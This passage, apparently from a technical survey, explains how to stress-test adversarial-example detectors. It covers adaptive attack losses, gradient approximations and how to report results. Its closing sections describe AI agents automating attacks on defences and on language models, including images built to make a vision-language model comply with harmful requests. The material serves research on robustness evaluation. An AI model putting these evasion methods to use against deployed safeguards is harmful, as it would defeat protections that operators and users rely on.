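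The two parts of this objective conflict, because the classifier will normally still label an image as a truck if its features stay close to those of a truck. Sabour and colleagues had shown that an attacker should instead match the features of a real image from the wrong class. The objective also leaves out the detector's score, so the attack could meet its objective and still produce images that the detector rejects.

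The secret seems to hide very little. The detector worked about equally well for every $k$ from 3 to 8. At $k = 4$, the largest gap between neighbouring primes is 36, so the choice of bit changes a pixel value by at most 0.0036, less than one brightness level. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, the rounded versions from two different secrets differ by an $L_2$ distance of at most 0.2. An attacker who guesses every bit at random therefore has nearly the same rounded image as the defender. The rounding also doesn't cancel an attack, since a budget of 8/255 is about 314 steps on this scale, far more than the largest gap.

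In the paper, rounding to primes gave a detection accuracy of 94%, while rounding to evenly spaced values gave only 62%. This gap is puzzling because two fine grids should give nearly the same distances between images. Either the evenly spaced grid was much coarser, or the detector responds to something other than the geometry described.

An attacker who knows the bits can drop the averaging and use the detector's actual score. The detector would then just compare an image's neighbours in pixel space with its neighbours in feature space. The paper reports that a clean image's neighbours among the rounded images have a nearly even mix of labels, so they reveal little about the image's correct class. An adversarial example with the features of a real frog would have frogs as neighbours in feature space and a mix of classes in pixel space, as a clean photograph of a frog does.

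## How to test a distance-based detector

To evade a detector that thresholds a distance or a density, an attacker has to move a single number past a known value, but the attacks in many published tests were too weak to do so. Carlini and Wagner (2017) proposed trying attacks that ignore the detector before attacks that target it, and asked for false positive rates alongside detection rates. Athalye and colleagues (2018) listed signs that misleading gradients have spoiled an attack, and ways to work around those gradients. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned these lessons into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

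By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, using only known techniques. They therefore described how they found each attack, including their first reading of the paper and code, the hypotheses they tried, and the final result.

### Fix the claim and the threshold

The tester first needs a claim that an experiment could contradict. Athalye and colleagues recommend stating the accuracy, the norm, the budget and the attacker's access together. A claim about a detector also needs a false positive rate. For example, the claim could be that, at a false positive rate of 1%, an attacker who knows all the parameters and has an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can cause errors that the detector accepts on at most 20% of CIFAR-10 test images.

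A claim of robustness should not depend on hiding how the detector works. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. A fixed random vector added to the network's output fails the second condition, since an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. The claim also should not assume that the attacker is limited to a few hundred search steps, because making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a detector more robust.

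The threshold $\tau$ requires clean images that played no part in building the detector. The tester can use three separate sets:

1. The training images supply the class means, covariances or neighbours.
2. A second set fixes $\tau$. For a false positive rate of 1%, $\tau$ is the score that 1% of these images exceed.
3. A third set checks the false positive rate.

The threshold has to be set on clean images that weren't used to fit the detector. One Mahalanobis detector rejected 77% of new clean images because the same set was used for both steps. The set used to choose the threshold also has to be large. If it has 1,000 images and the target false positive rate is 1%, only 10 of them lie above the threshold, and the true rate could easily be anywhere between 0.4% and 1.6% by chance.

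### Start with attacks that ignore the detector

Oblivious attacks are an easy way to eliminate weak detectors. When Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors this way, six were much less effective than believed. But passing this test is only weak evidence that a detector works, and according to the 2019 checklist, Carlini and Wagner regret not having made this explicit in 2017.

The attacks should cover a range of confidence levels, because a detector can catch examples at the decision boundary and far inside the wrong class, yet miss those with ordinary confidence. The tester should raise the confidence parameter $\kappa$ in small steps and run the detector on the results at each step. Any example that fools the classifier and passes the detector is already a successful attack, as high-confidence examples were against local intrinsic dimensionality. The others can serve as starting points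 for the adaptive attack.

### Write a loss for the score that decides

The adaptive attack should lower the same score that the detector compares with $\tau$, computed with every layer, weight and pre-processing step the detector uses. Ma and colleagues' attack on the local intrinsic dimensionality detector penalised only one layer, although the detector used them all. Lee and colleagues' search for garbage images left out the original image and the perturbation budget.

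Distance scores usually depend on the predicted class, which makes a targeted attack easier to write than an untargeted one. If the prediction switches from "frog" to "cat" during the search, the work spent on moving the features towards frogs may be wasted. With a fixed target class $t$, the attack can minimise

$$L_t(x') = \begin{cases} \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t & \text{if this margin is above } -\kappa, \\ D_t(x') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

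where $D_t(x')$ is the score the detector would give the input if the classifier labelled it $t$. The first line moves the image into the target class, and a small positive $\kappa$ makes it less likely to slip out again. The two lines may be on very different scales, so the tester should choose the final image by running the real classifier and detector, rather than by taking the lowest loss.

Tramèr and colleagues used a loss of this form against the adversarially trained detectors of Yin and colleagues. They ran 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. At a false positive rate of 5%, the attack reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%. For a version of the defence without a separate classifier, it reduced robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves by itself.

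Simple losses are easier to debug. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence directly if it has usable gradients, and adding terms only when the simpler attack fails. If a defence has many parts, one or two of them often provide most of the protection. For a detector that sums distances over layers, the tester can check which layers push failed attempts above the threshold and focus on them.

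### Replace steps that have no useful gradient

Some detectors round values, count votes or convert scores to ranks, and a small change in the input usually leaves the result unchanged. Athalye and colleagues keep the exact step when computing the output and use a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. Suppose a detector rounds a feature to one decimal place and then squares it. A feature of 0.47 becomes 0.5, and the score is 0.25. The true gradient is zero because of the rounding. If the attacker treats rounding in the backward pass as if it left the feature unchanged, the gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the attacker lowers the feature to reduce the score.

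Using the approximation on both the forward and backward passes worked much less well in their tests, and sometimes not at all. The approximation must also resemble the real step. Tramèr and colleagues warn that the method suits functions that are already almost differentiable and cannot handle arbitrary ones.

Another problem is a gradient that is accurate only very close to the current image. One defence kept the largest outputs in each layer and set the rest to zero, so very small changes to the image made the network's scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the current image. Their attack reduced accuracy to zero on the standard network, and from a claimed 50% to 0.16% on an adversarially trained one. Similar averaging might help against nearest-neighbour scores, whose gradients change abruptly when one neighbour replaces another.

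If the detector is random, each attack step should average the gradient over several draws. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing a single draw to test whether randomness is what stops an attack. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault unrelated to the randomness.

### Vary the settings and keep the best result for each image

If the loss is a weighted sum of the objectives, the tester should try a wide range of weights and then a finer range around the best ones. In Carlini's attack on trapdoors, the useful range was so narrow that a search over powers of ten would have missed it. Alternating between the objectives removes the need to choose a weight, but their gradients may still conflict.

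The number of steps, their size and the starting point also matter, whether or not the defence includes a detector. Tramèr and colleagues show how much they matter in their attack on a defence that had no detector, a group of networks trained to give diverse predictions. Its designers had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ten-step attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.01.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
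|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| Repeats of that attack | 0% |

Running the attack for more than 250 steps brought no further gain, which suggested that it had converged. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking convergence by doubling the number of steps, and report that using at least ten random starting points has worked well.

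The tester should then count an image as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on images 1, 2 and 3 out of five, and another on images 3, 4 and 5, each has a success rate of 60%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all five. When the defence includes a detector, an attack succeeds only if the same altered image both fools the classifier and evades the detector. If the detector is randomised, the tester should also rerun the chosen image with fresh random draws, because the best of many attempts may have succeeded by luck. Against two randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the image fooled the classifier in ten runs out of ten.

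### Signs that the attack has failed

An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because it can replace the input with a clean photograph of another class. A success rate well below 100% therefore points to a fault in the search, as it did with Ma and colleagues' attack.

Tramèr and colleagues saw the same sign in tests of a detector for speech recognition, where the designers' unlimited attack sometimes failed. The detector transcribes the beginning of a recording separately and checks whether the result matches the beginning of the full transcript. Tramèr and colleagues implemented the same loss and succeeded every time, with a median change of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended system. The designers' failures therefore probably came from a detail of their implementation.

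Attack success should also increase with the budget, because any perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. If a long attack does no better than a single-step attack, the search is probably stuck, but if doubling the steps of an already long attack changes nothing, the attack may have converged. After their initial attack on Yin and colleagues' detectors, Tramèr and colleagues doubled the steps to 200 and used ten random starts, which lowered the accuracy by only one more percentage point.

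An attack that uses less information about a defence should not be more successful than one that uses more. Athalye and colleagues found a case where it was, in a CIFAR-10 defence that encoded each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros. With adversarial training, the defence had kept 80% accuracy under its designers' direct attack, but adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced this to 67%, so the direct attack was missing adversarial examples. A direct attack that used a smooth substitute for the encoding reduced accuracy to 30%. It is an equally bad sign if a gradient attack fails where a gradient-free attack, or a search through 100,000 random perturbations, succeeds.

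A test can be inadequate without showing any of these signs. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning in the original evaluation of Roth and colleagues' noise test, but then defeated the test completely. Carlini and colleagues describe their own checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. As a further safeguard, testers can run a new attack on a model known to be weak, because an attack that fails there can't show whether a stronger model is robust.

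### Report one joint success rate

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images that the system originally labelled correctly and accepted. The classifier gets 900 of the altered images wrong, and the detector accepts 700 of them:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 620 | 280 | 900 |
| Correctly classified | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The attack succeeded on 620 of the 1,000 images, or 62%, meaning that each of these images both fooled the classifier and evaded the detector. Separate rates would show only that 90% fooled the classifier and 70% evaded the detector, so the joint rate could be anywhere from 60% to 70%. The range can be wider when the separate rates are lower. If 500 images fool the classifier and 500 evade the detector, the attack could have succeeded on any number from 0 to 500. Separate rates are even less informative if they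 come from different attacks.

The joint rate should also include errors on clean images. If the 1,000 images came from a test set of 1,070, and the system had already mislabelled or rejected the other 70, then it withstood the attack on 380 of 1,070 images. Its robust accuracy is at most 36%, since a better attack could lower it.

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting, at a minimum, detection at a false positive rate of 1%, though many later papers use 5%. The difference matters when attacks are rare. Among a million inputs with 1,000 adversarial examples, a detector that catches 90% of them stops 900. At a false positive rate of 5% it also rejects 49,950 ordinary inputs, compared with 9,990 at 1%.

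A full report would give the joint rate at several thresholds and budgets. The tester should rerun the attack for each threshold, or keep lowering the score as far as possible, because examples optimised to pass at one threshold may fail at a slightly stricter one even though the attacker could easily have adjusted them. The budgets should extend far enough for the attack to reach 100%. For an attack with no budget, the median perturbation size is the useful figure. The tester can check whether the claimed robustness is plausible by comparing it with the robustness of the best known classifier at half the budget.

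Carlini and Wagner also ask researchers to test on more than MNIST and to publish their code. Releasing the trained models matters too, because when Athalye's group examined the defences of 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as evaluating them.

### Attackers with less access

Robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to attackers who know less, but the reverse doesn't hold. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they are a weak test of a defence that claims robust accuracy below about 50%.

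A less informed attacker may fail where a white-box attack succeeds, but knowing only the detection method is often enough. Carlini and Wagner made examples against one copy of the dropout detector on MNIST, and 90% of them also succeeded against another copy trained on different data. Raising the mean $L_2$ perturbation by 15%, to 4.23, increased this to 98%. By contrast, Kaya and colleagues' feature-matching examples became much easier to detect when transferred to another network. A defender who expects attackers to lack the parameters should therefore measure transfer separately. Athalye and colleagues would still assume that these attackers know the architecture and training method and can query the system.

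### Whether recent papers follow the advice

*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) presents a detector that computes 51 statistics from the image itself, such as the share of high-frequency detail and the directions of edges. A small classifier then uses these statistics to decide whether the image is adversarial. The detector was at least 97.8% accurate when trained and tested on the same kind of attack. The main experiments use a fixed set of attacks and existing adversarial images, and none of the attacks target the detector.

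The paper's theoretical argument does not fill this gap. One theorem is that the total shift in the 51 statistics is at least as large as the shift in two of them. This is true by definition, and both shifts could still be tiny. Another theorem constructs a linear boundary between an image and its adversarial version, but the same construction separates any two images with different statistics, including two clean ones.

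Yang and colleagues also tested images altered to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Detection accuracy rose from 86.8% at a perturbation budget of 16/255 to 98.2% with no limit. An adaptive attack should never become easier to detect as its budget grows. With equal numbers of clean and altered images, 86.8% accuracy could mean a false positive rate as high as about 26%. A fairer test could attack the version of the detector that uses a small neural network, replacing the edge histogram with smooth substitutes, and then try the resulting images on the version that uses decision trees.

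Researchers tested several detectors from 2026 against attacks designed for them, but the searches had gaps. For example, the attack on *GeoDetect* used a single fixed weight, and the attack on *USAD* ran for only five steps. Vashagh and Razavi-Far followed more of the advice by running several different searches and measuring evasion only among attacks that fooled the classifier.

### AI agents as testers

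Adaptive attacks take expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI agents can carry out these attacks on 51 implementations of defences from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half its value on clean images. The best agent on the research code broke 11 of the 51 implementations, and the best on the simplified code broke 18 of the 24.

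In the final version of their paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that a combination of agents broke 37% of the research defences and 87% of the simplified ones. AI models have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

In March 2026, *Claudini* reported that AI agents had found white-box attacks on language models that outperformed all 30-plus existing methods in its comparison. The agents mostly recombined known ideas. Tramèr and colleagues had also needed only known techniques for their thirteen attacks, which makes their doubts about automation less convincing today. *Claudini* proposes that any new defence should at least withstand attacks by such agents, although its results concern language models rather than feature-space detectors.
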